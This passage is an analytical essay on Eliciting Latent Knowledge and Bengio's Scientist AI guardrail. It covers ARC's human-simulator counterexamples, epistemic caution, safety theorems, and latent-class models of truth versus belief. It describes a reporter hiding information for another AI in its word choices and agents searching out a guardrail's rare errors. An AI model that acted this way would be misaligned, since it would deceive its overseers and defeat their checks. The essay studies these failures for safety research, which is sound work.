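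Entrants tried to fix this by rewarding answers that helped a second AI with tasks such as guessing the predictor's state, since random answers would be hard to use. But the reporter could instead hide information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as those about events on the far side of the moon. Simple restrictions block the simpler codes. To defeat those restrictions, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that a reporter could efficiently encode information in its choice among plausible stories, and it awarded prizes to proposals that forced it to add this assumption.

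### How much the counterexamples prove

Two of these claims follow from the setup. Reporters that give the same answers to all the training questions have the same loss, and a reporter that copies the labellers' mistakes has a lower loss than one that doesn't. The rest are conceivable worst cases. ARC lists the conditions that make ELK especially hard, including that translation can be arbitrarily complex, that human reasoning is easy to simulate by comparison, and that the predictor can sometimes predict people's beliefs before it can determine the truth. ARC invites entrants to argue that some of these conditions are impossible or can't all hold at once. It has not shown that any trained network satisfies them all.

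Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and the report says it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty "at all". Friedl and colleagues later proved an impossibility theorem that does not depend on these counterexamples.

A series of conceivable failures is still a problem for anyone hoping to rely on a particular training method. Each remedy gives the direct reporter an advantage under some conditions, and nobody knows in advance whether a powerful AI will meet them. Scientist AI also differs from ARC's vault in a way that removes one of the direct reporter's main advantages.

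### The model of speakers is already paid for

ARC's human simulator has to include a model of human judgement that the predictor may not otherwise need. Scientist AI needs such a model anyway, because most of its training data are records of what people said. In an interview with Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast on April 16, 2026, Wiblin suggested that the system would mainly work out what is true and learn what people say as a side effect. Bengio disagreed, saying that there is too little verified information about the world and that the system would learn mostly from people's statements.

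To predict those records, the Predictor has to model what people can see, how they reason, what they already believe and when they lie. It must do this whether factual syntax comes to stand for the truth variable or the belief variable, so the need to model people is no longer an argument against the belief variable.

Let *H* be the number of bits needed to describe human judgement, *T* the number needed to translate the system's own model of the world into human concepts, and *s* the number needed to connect factual questions to a model of human judgement that already exists. In ARC's vault, the human simulator is simpler if

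*H* < *T*.

In Scientist AI, both alternatives include *H*, so it cancels. Reporting human judgement is simpler if

*s* < *T*.

In the earlier example, *H* was 10 million bits and *T* was 1 million, so a complexity penalty favoured the direct reporter by 9 million bits. If *s* is 1,000 bits, the same penalty now favours the human simulator by 999,000 bits. The result reverses because the penalty no longer counts a component that the system already had, even if the predictor is no more alien than before.

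The figures are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities in a trained network. LawZero could also fairly reply that the Predictor may have already learned part of the translation, too. To predict that a chemist will call a compound soluble, the Predictor may first have to represent that the compound dissolved in front of her. It would then already have the fact in human terms, and connecting factual questions to that fact might be no harder than connecting them to her belief.

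The reply is strongest where people can see what they are talking about. In the tampered vault, people's statements depend on the video, so the Predictor can predict them without putting the theft into human terms. It will have learned about stolen diamonds from thefts that somebody noticed, where "the diamond is gone" and "people would find that the diamond is gone" are both true.

Scientist AI differs from the vault in another way, which favours LawZero. Nobody marks its answers to unverified questions as right or wrong during training, so it cannot gain by copying a labeller's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues require "X is true" to appear among the possible explanations of a claim, and they expect its links to other statements and to measurements to fix its meaning. In ARC's terms, this is a consistency check. The vault's reporter would have to devise a false story that passed such a check,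 but Scientist AI could draw on the beliefs of well-informed people, which are already fairly consistent. Those beliefs contain some contradictions, so a strict enough check could still favour the truth. How much it would help depends on how often the contradictions appear in the data.

A reporter might also answer directly on some subjects and imitate people on others. One group of contest entrants proposed starting with a weak predictor, for which translation is easy, and updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves, in the hope that an honest reporter would stay honest. The Alignment Research Center objected that the predictor might acquire a completely new way of modelling part of the world, and that adding a human simulator for that part could be easier than learning a new translation. A Scientist AI with this mixture might report its own beliefs about chemistry, where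 it had many measurements, and expert opinion about history, where it had mostly testimony. Checking its answers about chemistry would not reveal that it was imitating experts on history.

### Critics of the earlier proposal

Researchers raised ELK as an objection to Bengio's plans before the 2025 paper on Scientist AI. The LessWrong discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* concerns an earlier version in which an AI would track many hypotheses about the world, weighted by probability. Before acting, it would check whether any plausible hypothesis predicted serious harm.

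The first critic is almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Another participant calls him Ryan, and he links to his own work on detecting when an AI has tampered with measurements, a subject on which Greenblatt lists a post among his writings. He argued that nearly all the interesting work lay in finding out whether a hypothesis predicts harm, which he called a very general form of ELK. A hypothesis might predict the world perfectly without giving people any way to tell whether someone gets hurt. He feared that the researchers would concentrate on reliable probabilistic inference, which he didn't think was the main difficulty.

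The same participant mentions a critic called Fabien, probably Fabien Roger, then a colleague of Greenblatt's. He seems to be the one who wrote that the idea "does not bypass ELK". He pointed out that a large neural network trained by Bayesian methods is no easier to read than an ordinary one. If an AI reports that it is sure an unfamiliar action is safe, it may be right for reasons that people can't follow, or its report may be false. He asked what information the trainers could use to tell these cases apart.

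A defender of the plan replied that the AI could avoid choosing between the two reporters by keeping a range of definitions of harm, including both "this outcome is bad" and "a person would judge this outcome bad". It could hold back from any action that met at least one of them. The right definition could then block a harmful action even if the AI did not know which definition was right.

The critics thought this moved the difficulty elsewhere. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley observed that an AI which considered every possible definition of harm would be safe and completely useless. He thought that choosing a set that includes the right definition and still lets the AI act would be about as hard as finding the right definition. Greenblatt gave the example of a simple rule that would keep a fair amount of probability, "There is harm whenever a person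 wouldn't understand what is going on." An AI that obeyed it would refuse to do anything unfamiliar.

LawZero's current design partly answers this criticism. The Explainer has to state its hypotheses in ordinary language and the Predictor gives each statement a probability, so the system's opinion about harm should be found in the probabilities it gives to statements about harm. Critics can still ask whether such a number is the probability of harm or the probability that informed people would expect harm.

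### What Bengio says about ELK

In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said he suspected current language models already represent what is true and then distort it in what they say. Bengio agreed, because he thinks reasoning about the truth helps a system predict. He also said, before Wiblin raised the subject, that his design "doesn't completely solve the ELK challenge".

Bengio explained the problem to Wiblin in much the same way as ARC does. He argued that his design, Scientist AI, avoids some of the difficulty, partly because of its separate factual syntax. He also said that ELK research usually assumes the latent variables are anonymous, so nobody knows where in the network to look for the AI's beliefs. Scientist AI's latent variables are English sentences, and the network can work out what a new sentence means from its words. The network may hold other beliefs that it cannot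 express this way, but he expects it to answer any natural-language question honestly.

Named variables would help find the system's answer, but they do less to show what the answer is about. ARC's reporter also answers ordinary English questions, and the human simulator gets the stolen diamond wrong even though it has what it needs to understand the words. To rule out this kind of error, Bengio also needs his claim that the network will apply a sentence's ordinary meaning when it evaluates that sentence in factual syntax. That may be true, but a network could understand a sentence and still have learned to answer it with informed opinion.

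Later in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether the system could do without verified facts altogether. Bengio said it could not, because as well as representing the truth internally, the system has to learn a language in which people can ask about it, and it learns that language from verified theorems and program outputs. Wiblin could imagine this carrying over well to subjects such as psychology, but also "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the system would lack confidence and give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

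The failure ARC describes would look quite different. If the system learned to treat factual statements as statements about what a human would believe, it could give confident but wrong answers, such as the 97% answer about the stolen diamond.

Bengio said that a language model would repeat that the Earth is flat if it read the claim often enough. Wiblin objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories, and Bengio accepted this for models that aren't playing the part of a believer. He thought prejudice that most people share was better evidence, because models do reproduce it. He said Scientist AI should be less prone to this because its explanation of what people say has to fit with everything else it has learned. That would help if measurements or other records contradicted the prejudice. But if experts shared it and nothing in the data contradicted it, a system that had learned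 to report informed opinion would repeat it with confidence.

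## The case that confident answers are enough

People might be able to use an AI safely without learning everything it knows, as long as they can rely on its confident answers. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes this as a substitute for a full solution to ELK.

### True, false or unknown

Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier that returns "true" if its probability for a statement is close enough to 1, "false" if the probability is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With cut-offs at 5% and 95%, a probability of 97% becomes "true" and 60% becomes "unknown".

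The classifier learns from statements whose truth is certain, such as proven theorems. Bengio expects that, as its data and computing power grow, it will learn to recognise statements that follow deductively from what it has been given. Its builders can supply only the deductions that their own algorithms can find. A very capable system might invent better algorithms and deduce more, or it might learn to recognise only the kinds of deduction people can make. The worst outcome, he says, is that the system recognises that a statement follows but doesn't report it.

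*A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a set of slides from October 2 (Bengio, 2025), describes the same idea with two sets of facts. The smaller set contains the facts that human science can establish, and the larger one contains all true facts. The classifier trains only on positive examples and may answer "I don't know". It could learn the smaller set, or any expansion of it that stays within the larger one. In either case, people could rely on the classifier because every statement it labelled "true" would be true.

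But the classifier could also learn the set of statements that well-informed people accept. That set includes nearly everything that human science has established, along with some falsehoods, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" when a thief has left a perfect fake. A classifier that learned it would get the positive examples right. Only a verified denial can show that the learned set is too large, and nobody has verified that the diamond in the vault is a fake. Bengio therefore needs a reason to expect the answer "unknown" where people would be confidently wrong.

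### Caution relative to the posterior

Bengio and colleagues give the promise a precise form, which they call *epistemic caution*. Let Q be the Predictor's probability for a statement, P the probability that the ideal posterior assigns to it, and ρ a tolerance between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails to be cautious about the statement if either

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or

Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. A Predictor that returns 50% for every statement never fails, because it is never confident, but it is also useless. Caution is therefore valuable only if the Predictor is also accurate.

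Proposition 4.14 is that enough training makes these failures vanishingly rare. The proof is short:

1. In every failure, Q and P differ by more than ρ/2. In the example, one is above 95% and the other below 90%, or one is below 5% and the other above 10%.
2. Assumption 4.13 supplies a margin δ that shrinks to zero as training continues. The share of questions on which Q and P differ by more than δ also shrinks to zero.
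3. At some point δ falls below ρ/2. From then on, every failure is one of the questions on which Q and P differ by more than δ, so the share of failures shrinks to zero too.

This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior. If it does, it will stop giving confident answers where the posterior is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues do not prove that any real training process converges this way. They say that nobody can compute the posterior exactly in general, and they leave the size of the resulting errors to future work.

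Assumption 4.13 also concerns the share of questions that come up in use, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular question. The Predictor may still be overconfident on some questions after any finite amount of training. Bengio and colleagues compare these questions to experiments that overturn a well-established scientific theory by testing it in conditions nobody had tried before.

Rare failures matter more when something is searching for them. Suppose the Predictor is wrongly confident that a plan is safe in one case out of a million. Someone who submits ten plans a day would wait about 270 years, on average, for the first such case. An AI agent that generates ten million similar plans would find about ten on average, and if those plans score well on its own goals, it will choose them. Taking questions after his talk, Bengio said that researchers would have to design agents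 not to exploit Scientist AI's weaknesses. The July paper excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

Epistemic caution puts no limit on how much the system withholds, so knowledge that never reaches its answers does not count as a failure.

### Asking about a probability

Most questions about safety concern the future, and the answer rarely follows deductively from the data. For example, nobody can deduce whether a new drug will harm a patient next year. Bengio avoids this problem by asking about the probability of harm. A statement such as "the probability of this event is between 0.9 and 0.95" is definitely either true or false, provided that "the probability" means the posterior probability.

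In the weather example from the first section, a warm reading raised the probability of sunshine to 0.8. "The sun is shining" is still uncertain after that reading, but "the posterior probability of sunshine is between 0.75 and 0.85" is true whether or not the sun is shining. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so we can check this statement with arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to things that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intentions.

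Users can take the Predictor's ordinary probability and leave a margin for error, as Claim 4.18 describes, instead of asking it the interval question separately. Suppose they will accept a plan if the posterior probability of harm is below 5%, and the Predictor is nearly always within 2 percentage points of the posterior. They should then require its estimate to be below 3%.

A question can have a definite answer that is very hard to compute. If the calculation is too long, the classifier may return "unknown" even for an interval question. That fits Bengio's account, because returning "unknown" is another way of withholding an answer.

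A more serious difficulty is that the interval question contains the original words. The meaning of "The posterior probability of harm is below 5%" depends on what "harm" refers to in the posterior. If it refers to whether people would see harm, the answer can be mathematically correct and still give no warning of harm that people would miss. Bengio and colleagues recognise this dependence, and their argument for Claim 4.18 relies on Assumption 4.11, that the Predictor will interpret ordinary language adequately.

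### Deciding which actions to allow

Bengio wants to use Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, a check on another AI that people do not fully trust. When the other AI proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the surrounding software blocks it if the estimate is too high. Bengio would also block the action if the Predictor's answer were "unknown". This may block some useful actions, but a dangerous one gets through only if the Predictor confidently and wrongly predicts no harm.

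The July paper applies a similar check to the Predictor's own answers, since releasing an answer can also have consequences. The system compares the *log-odds* of harm if it releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds go up by about 0.70. A rise from 1% to 1.1% adds about 0.096. With a limit of 0.1, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second.

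Many small increases can add up to a large one. If fifty answers each added 0.096 to the log-odds, a 1% risk would rise to about 55%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total increase over the whole deployment. They have to assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would stay within that limit, and say that anyone deploying the system must check this assumption for the specific harm and setting.

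The guardrail also relies on inaction being safe. If an AI runs a hospital's ventilators, blocking its actions could kill someone. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis and that an agent would need a cautious default action.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio says this should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding harm.

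### Withholding is different from imitating

Bengio's worst case and ARC's human simulator are easy to confuse because both are limited by what people understand. The system in Bengio's worst case withholds confident answers unless a person could validly reach them from the evidence. ARC's human simulator gives a confident answer whenever a person would, even if that person is wrong.

Even a clear picture of the diamond does not logically prove that it is there, so suppose a user asks the interval question "Is the posterior probability that the diamond is on the pedestal above 95%?" The answers would be:

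| What the evidence supports | What a person concludes | Direct reporter | Withholding system | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and a person could work this out | It is there | True | True | True |
| The diamond is there, but only the AI can work this out | Not sure | True | Unknown | Unknown |
| The diamond is gone, but only the AI can work this out | It is there | False | Unknown | True |

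The withholding system and the human simulator differ only in the last row. A guardrail using the withholding system would stop the plan, while one using the human simulator would let the thieves take the diamond.

Bengio blurs this difference in his talk when he describes the worst case as a system that reveals only "the things that humans would say can be deduced to be true". People sometimes say that a conclusion follows when it doesn't. In mathematics a proof checker can catch the mistake, so a system trained on verified proofs has examples of the difference between a valid deduction and a convincing one, but no such checker exists for claims about the diamond.

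The difference between the two systems is semantic coverage (Definition 4.5), which requires the Predictor to give some weight to a statement's intended meaning. The human simulator treats "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a statement about what a person would conclude, and gives no weight to the possibility that it is about the diamond. A Predictor with semantic coverage would give that possibility some weight, and so would be less confident.

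The weight does not have to be large. Suppose the guardrail blocks any plan with more than a 5% probability of theft, and that the Predictor would put theft at 97% on the intended meaning and 3% on the human-opinion meaning. If it gives the intended meaning a weight of *w*, its estimate is

0.97*w* + 0.03(1 − *w*),

which is above 5% once *w* is more than about 2.1%. So Bengio's position can survive even if the Predictor thinks the wrong meaning is much more likely. But if a simplicity prior favours the wrong meaning by ten bits and the data don't distinguish the two, *w* is only about 0.1%. The estimate is then 3.1%, and the plan goes ahead.

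Epistemic caution does not guarantee even this small weight. Bengio and colleagues list caution and semantic coverage as separate conditions for an accurate Predictor. They derive caution from convergence to the posterior, but they rely on Assumption 4.11 for coverage. Bengio's fallback therefore requires less than the claim that the answers are the model's own beliefs, but both depend on that assumption.

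ARC could accept an AI that withholds a good deal of what it knows. Christiano and colleagues say they are mainly interested in "narrow" elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. In their example, someone has kidnapped a person and put a lookalike in front of the camera. The AI need not explain how this happened, especially if the method involves technology that people don't understand, but it must not tell people that this is the same person having a normal day. A system that answered "unknown" would at least warn them that something might be wrong.

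When asked which part of his programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the latent variables. He has arguments that their meanings should not drift, but said he could not completely rule out drift. He suggested testing whether the variables mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. Like the tests in the July paper, this test could fail to detect that the variables represent human opinion, because an ordinary language model learns from human writing and could make the same mistake.

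### When the posterior contains the mistake

The definition of epistemic caution compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with the world. Suppose the posterior gives nearly all its weight to explanations in which "harm" behaves like "people would see harm". For a plan with a hidden danger, the posterior probability of "harm" could then be 1%, even though other parts of the posterior represent the danger correctly. A Predictor that also returned 1% would be confidently wrong about the danger but still cautious under this definition, and further training would only bring it closer to the same wrong answer.

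LawZero's mathematics rules this out by definition, but a system that approximates the posterior has no access to that definition. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they write that the posterior can "entertain multiple interpretations" of harm. If it can spread probability over several interpretations of what people mean, it can also give the most probability to the wrong one.

A stronger convergence assumption would not fix this, because even a Predictor that matched the posterior on every possible question would repeat the mistake. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues raises a similar concern, since it covers systems that respond optimally to every change in their environment. In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and works out the wind from other measurements. A system that adaptable can still aim at the answer its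 evaluator would approve.

### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues have a separate argument for safety, which they say does not require a full solution to ELK. Theorem 5.26 gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if, compared with always withholding, deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment.

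The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their error score. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are still random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof starts from the definitions of *C* and *R*, which imply that the dangerous share within each band is at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely the trained Predictor is to fall in each band, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. For example, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

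The case for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares making these errors by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If 1% of moves are good enough at each turn, the chance of randomly choosing 100 good moves in a row is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The July paper describes a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

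Errors caused by a misreading would not be independent. If the Predictor takes "harm" to mean "harm that people would notice", that one mistake could lead it to approve all 10,000 messages. If one in a thousand Predictors in some band has this misreading, and the misreading is enough to make a Predictor dangerous, then *R* is at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix. They say their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie along "flat directions", which are changes to the Predictor that hardly affect its error score. A misreading could be such a change, since it alters the answers only in unusual cases.

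Training might also make the misreading more common, because the misreading is a simple way to explain what people write. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. That removes one reason for a Predictor to become dangerous, but the misreading could spread without such a reward.

The theorem offers even less protection if the posterior contains the same misreading, because its definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's probability of harm. If "harm" in the posterior means harm that people would notice, a Predictor that allows hidden harm may not count as dangerous, and the harm could happen without violating the inequality. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

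In Appendix C.4, they respond to the worry about meaning by arguing that isolated misunderstandings would do little damage, because only a systematic drift in meaning could sustain a harmful plan. They expect such a drift to be rare and to conflict with paraphrases and logical implications that the training enforces. Where the meaning remains unclear, they rely on semantic coverage to keep the dangerous interpretation under consideration, which would make the guardrail stricter.

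This answer is reasonable if the Predictor has the meaning of "harm" wrong and the posterior has it right. Bengio and colleagues say that a systematic collapse of meaning in the direction of harm would put a Predictor in the dangerous set, and in that case it would. But if the posterior has the same error, the Predictor may fall outside the dangerous set, and the bound then does not apply to it. In Appendix C.4, they mention inadequate semantic coverage as one way harmful drift in meaning could arise, but the theorem does not limit how likely that is.

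## Which hidden variable best explains what people say

People say that a diamond is in a vault because they believe it is there, and they usually believe it because it is. Bengio and colleagues rely on this sequence in their case for Assumption 4.10, but they compare a model containing the facts with only one alternative, which treats each statement as unexplained. They don't consider a model in which beliefs explain the statements and the facts don't appear. Belief is the last step before speech, so such a model might explain the statements at least as well as the one containing the facts.

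### Belief comes between the fact and the statement

The truth affects the evidence people see, the evidence affects what they believe, and their beliefs affect what they say. After tampering, the evidence no longer depends on the truth, because the video shows the diamond whether or not it is there.

One variable *screens off* another from an outcome if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the outcome. Here belief screens off truth from assertion:

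P(assertion | belief, truth) = P(assertion | belief).

The owner is just as likely to say "it is there" after the theft as before it, because she has no evidence of the theft. This remains roughly true even if she might lie, because whether she lies depends on what she wants and believes, and an undetected theft affects neither.

Someone who doesn't know what the owner believes can still use the truth as a clue to her belief. The Predictor is in that position. Bengio and colleagues class people's beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor would have to infer them from the records, just as it has to infer the facts.

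The equation also applies only to the speaker's belief. If a thief confesses a year later, the theft has affected the records through the thief's statement, and a model containing only the owner's belief will not predict the confession. ELK is about cases where the truth never reaches the records by such a route, or reaches them only after the harm is done.

### Two witnesses

The following example does not come from any of the works discussed here, and its figures are invented. Scenes in the vault are of three kinds:

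| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Would people believe it is there? | Share of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is stolen | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Thieves take it in plain view | No | No | 10% |
| Thieves take it and tamper with the camera | No | Yes | 1% |

Two witnesses watch the video and report separately. Each says "it is there" with probability 0.95 if people would believe it is there, and 0.05 if they would not. The 5% error rate covers slips such as looking at the wrong monitor, and the two witnesses' slips are independent.

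Thefts make up 11% of scenes. Among those, the share in which both witnesses say "it is there" is

(0.10 × 0.05² + 0.01 × 0.95²) / 0.11 ≈ 8.4%.

Now take a model whose only hidden variable is the truth, and which treats the witnesses as independent once the truth is known. A single witness says "it is there" in

(0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) / 0.11 ≈ 13.2%

of thefts. The model squares this figure and predicts that both will say so in only 1.7% of thefts. The real figure is almost five times as high, because the same tampering fools both witnesses.

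A model whose hidden variable is belief doesn't have this problem. Once we know what people would believe, the only remaining errors are slips, which are independent, so the model predicts the correct frequency for every combination of the two reports. One could repair the truth-only model by adding a rule that witnesses are sometimes wrong together, but the rule would have to depend on whether the video is misleading, which amounts to adding the belief variable.

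The belief model describes the data in only about 2 fewer bits per 1,000 scenes than the truth model. If the belief model itself took ten more bits to state, the total description would still be shorter for datasets larger than about 5,000 scenes.

### What latent class models recover

Statisticians have long used models of this kind to estimate the truth from conflicting reports. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed one for estimating patients' "true response" from recorded answers, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a workhorse for combining labels from many annotators. Their model is a *latent class model*, meaning it sorts items into hidden classes. Each item has one hidden "ground-truth" label, and each annotator has a table of probabilities for giving each answer, for each possible label. The key assumption is that the annotators' answers are independent given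 the hidden label.

To fit the model, Dawid and Skene used the current guess about each annotator's reliability to estimate the hidden labels, used those labels to update the reliabilities, and repeated the two steps. Annotators who often agree with the others get higher reliability estimates, so their answers count for more.

They had no proof that the data would determine the answer, as *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes. Others later supplied proofs. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) derives results for a wide range of such models from a theorem about three observed variables, and its approach needs at least that many. The two witnesses are therefore too few, but a third like them would be enough.

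With three witnesses and plenty of scenes, the model would find one class containing 90% of scenes and another containing 10%, and each witness's report would differ from the class label 5% of the time. These figures match belief, because the method recovers the variable that, once known, makes the reports independent of one another, and in the vault example that variable is belief. Classes based on the truth would divide the scenes 89 to 11, and each witness would be wrong in 13.2% of thefts. A researcher who followed the usual practice would therefore label estimates of what people believe as "ground truth".

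This would also make the researcher overconfident. If all three witnesses say "it is there", the model assigns that label a probability of 99.998%, but the diamond is there in only 98.9% of such scenes. More witnesses would push the model's figure closer to 100%, but the real figure cannot exceed 0.89/0.90, about 98.9%, because every witness is watching the same video.

Anthropologists arrived at nearly the same mathematics for a different hidden variable. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) wanted to interview members of a culture without knowing the right answers in advance. They assume that the whole group has one fixed answer key, which stands for "whatever the cultural reality is", and that informants' answers are independent given that key. They then use agreement among informants to estimate both the key and how much each informant knows. In one of their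 examples, Aguaruna informants were asked to name the varieties of manioc growing in gardens. They point out "structural identities" between their model and latent structure analysis, the older family that includes latent class models.

This makes no difference for plant names, because a variety's local name is just what knowledgeable locals call it, but it does for the diamond. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) observes that using a cultural consensus model to find correct answers means assuming that the consensus is correct. The fitted equations don't test that assumption.

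People's answers can sometimes reveal the truth even when most of them are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers also asked people to predict how others would vote, then chose the answer that got more votes than predicted. Suppose 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. People who know these figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than predicted.

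Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions that have opposite correct answers but draw the same votes, with the same confidence, from ideal respondents. No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. A system that learned how people's expectations about one another relate to the facts could correct a popular mistake from testimony alone. That counts in LawZero's favour wherever somebody knows the answer. But Prelec and colleagues accept that their method is limited by the information available to respondents, and in the tampered vault no witness has any information about the theft.

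### When adding the truth improves the predictions

If a model of the vault only has to predict what the witnesses say, and it already has a variable for belief, adding a variable for truth doesn't improve its predictions. *Incomplete graphical model inference via latent tree aggregation* (2017) describes the general difficulty. A hidden variable can be recovered if several observed variables branch off from it, but recovering a chain of hidden variables, or a hidden variable at the end of a branch, is "hopeless". In the vault, the witnesses' reports branch off from belief, and a chain runs back from belief through evidence to truth.

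The obvious remedy is to add data that depend on the truth by another route. Put a weight sensor under the pedestal that is right 99% of the time, and send its readings to a log that the witnesses cannot see. Suppose both witnesses say "it is there" and the sensor reads "empty". The three kinds of scene contribute

nothing stolen: 0.89 × 0.95² × 0.01 ≈ 0.00803

stolen in plain view: 0.10 × 0.05² × 0.99 ≈ 0.00025

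stolen with tampering: 0.01 × 0.95² × 0.99 ≈ 0.00893.

Dividing by the total gives a probability of 0.47 that the diamond is there and 0.99 that people would believe it is. Someone who knows how the vault works can now tell truth and belief apart.

A system that has to learn how the vault works from the records still can't distinguish whether the diamond is there from whether people would believe it is, because the belief variable alone fits the reports and the sensor readings exactly. In the belief model, the sensor reads "empty" in 2.1% of the scenes where people would believe the diamond is there, and all of those readings are noise. More than half of them are actually correct detections of hidden thefts, but nothing in the data contradicts the model.

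Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, give the condition that explains this. They consider models whose links form a tree, with only one path between any two variables. If a hidden variable in such a model has fewer than three neighbours, one can remove it without changing the predicted frequencies of anything observed. With one sensor, truth has only two neighbours, belief and the reading, so a direct link from belief to the reading can replace it without changing those frequencies.

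Adding a second sensor gives truth a third neighbour. This sensor is also right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In scenes where people would believe the diamond is there, both sensors read "empty" 1.1% of the time. In the belief model, this takes two unrelated malfunctions, so the predicted rate is 0.04%, about 25 times too low. Belief alone therefore can't explain how often the sensors agree. Since truth alone couldn't explain how often the witnesses agreed, only a model with both variables predicts both patterns correctly.

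The next table shows how many more bits a model with one hidden variable needs to record 1,000 scenes than a model with both. Each variable has the same probabilities as in the example.

| What the records contain | Truth only | Belief only |
|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses | 2 | 0 |
| Two witnesses and one sensor | 11 | 0 |
| Two witnesses and two sensors | 18 | 33 |

In the last row, truth is the better choice even for a model that can have only one hidden variable. The number of extra bits needed when truth is left out also grows with the data. At 33 bits per 1,000 scenes, a million scenes would require 33,000 extra bits, far more than it takes to describe one additional variable.

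Truth can have enough neighbours even when the dataset contains no measurements. Suppose three groups of chemists test a compound's solubility in their own laboratories, and each group's belief shapes what its members publish. Each group's shared belief explains why its members agree, and the compound's actual solubility explains why the three groups agree with each other, so the solubility has the three beliefs as neighbours. This explanation works because the groups gathered their evidence separately. If all three had relied on the same faulty reference book, the book's contents would explain their agreement instead.

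This is good evidence for Assumption 4.10. Science, journalism and ordinary life are full of facts that reach people by several routes, and a system that left those facts out would predict its data badly. A system needs a model of the world however good its model of human opinion is.

The same reasoning limits what the system can learn about a particular fact. The variable behind the two sensors is whatever makes their readings agree. If thieves leave a fake that weighs the same as the diamond, both sensors will register the weight correctly but fail to detect the theft. The variable is then "something of the right weight is on the pedestal". The diamond affects the readings through this variable, just as it affects people's reports through their beliefs. To distinguish the diamond from its weight, the system would need records that depend on the diamond and not on the weight, such as optical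 tests. No such records would exist if a plan made every instrument give the reading expected from the real diamond.

### Which variable has the name

Suppose the system has plenty of data from two sensors and has learned both variables correctly. In some scene both witnesses say "it is there" and both sensors read "empty". The calculation has the same form as before, with the sensor's probability squared, and gives

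truth: 0.009

belief: 0.97.

The system has inferred that a hidden theft almost certainly occurred. If the names of the two variables are swapped and nothing else changes, the system still predicts every record exactly as well, because the witnesses' reports still depend on one variable and the sensor readings on the other, with the same probabilities. But its answer to a user who asks "Is the diamond there?" changes from 0.9% to 97%.

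In the renamed model, in 1% of scenes the diamond is there but people would believe it has gone, the witnesses respond to the diamond itself, and the weight sensors respond to what people believe. This sounds absurd to us because we know what witnesses and weight sensors are, but the frequencies in the data don't include that knowledge.

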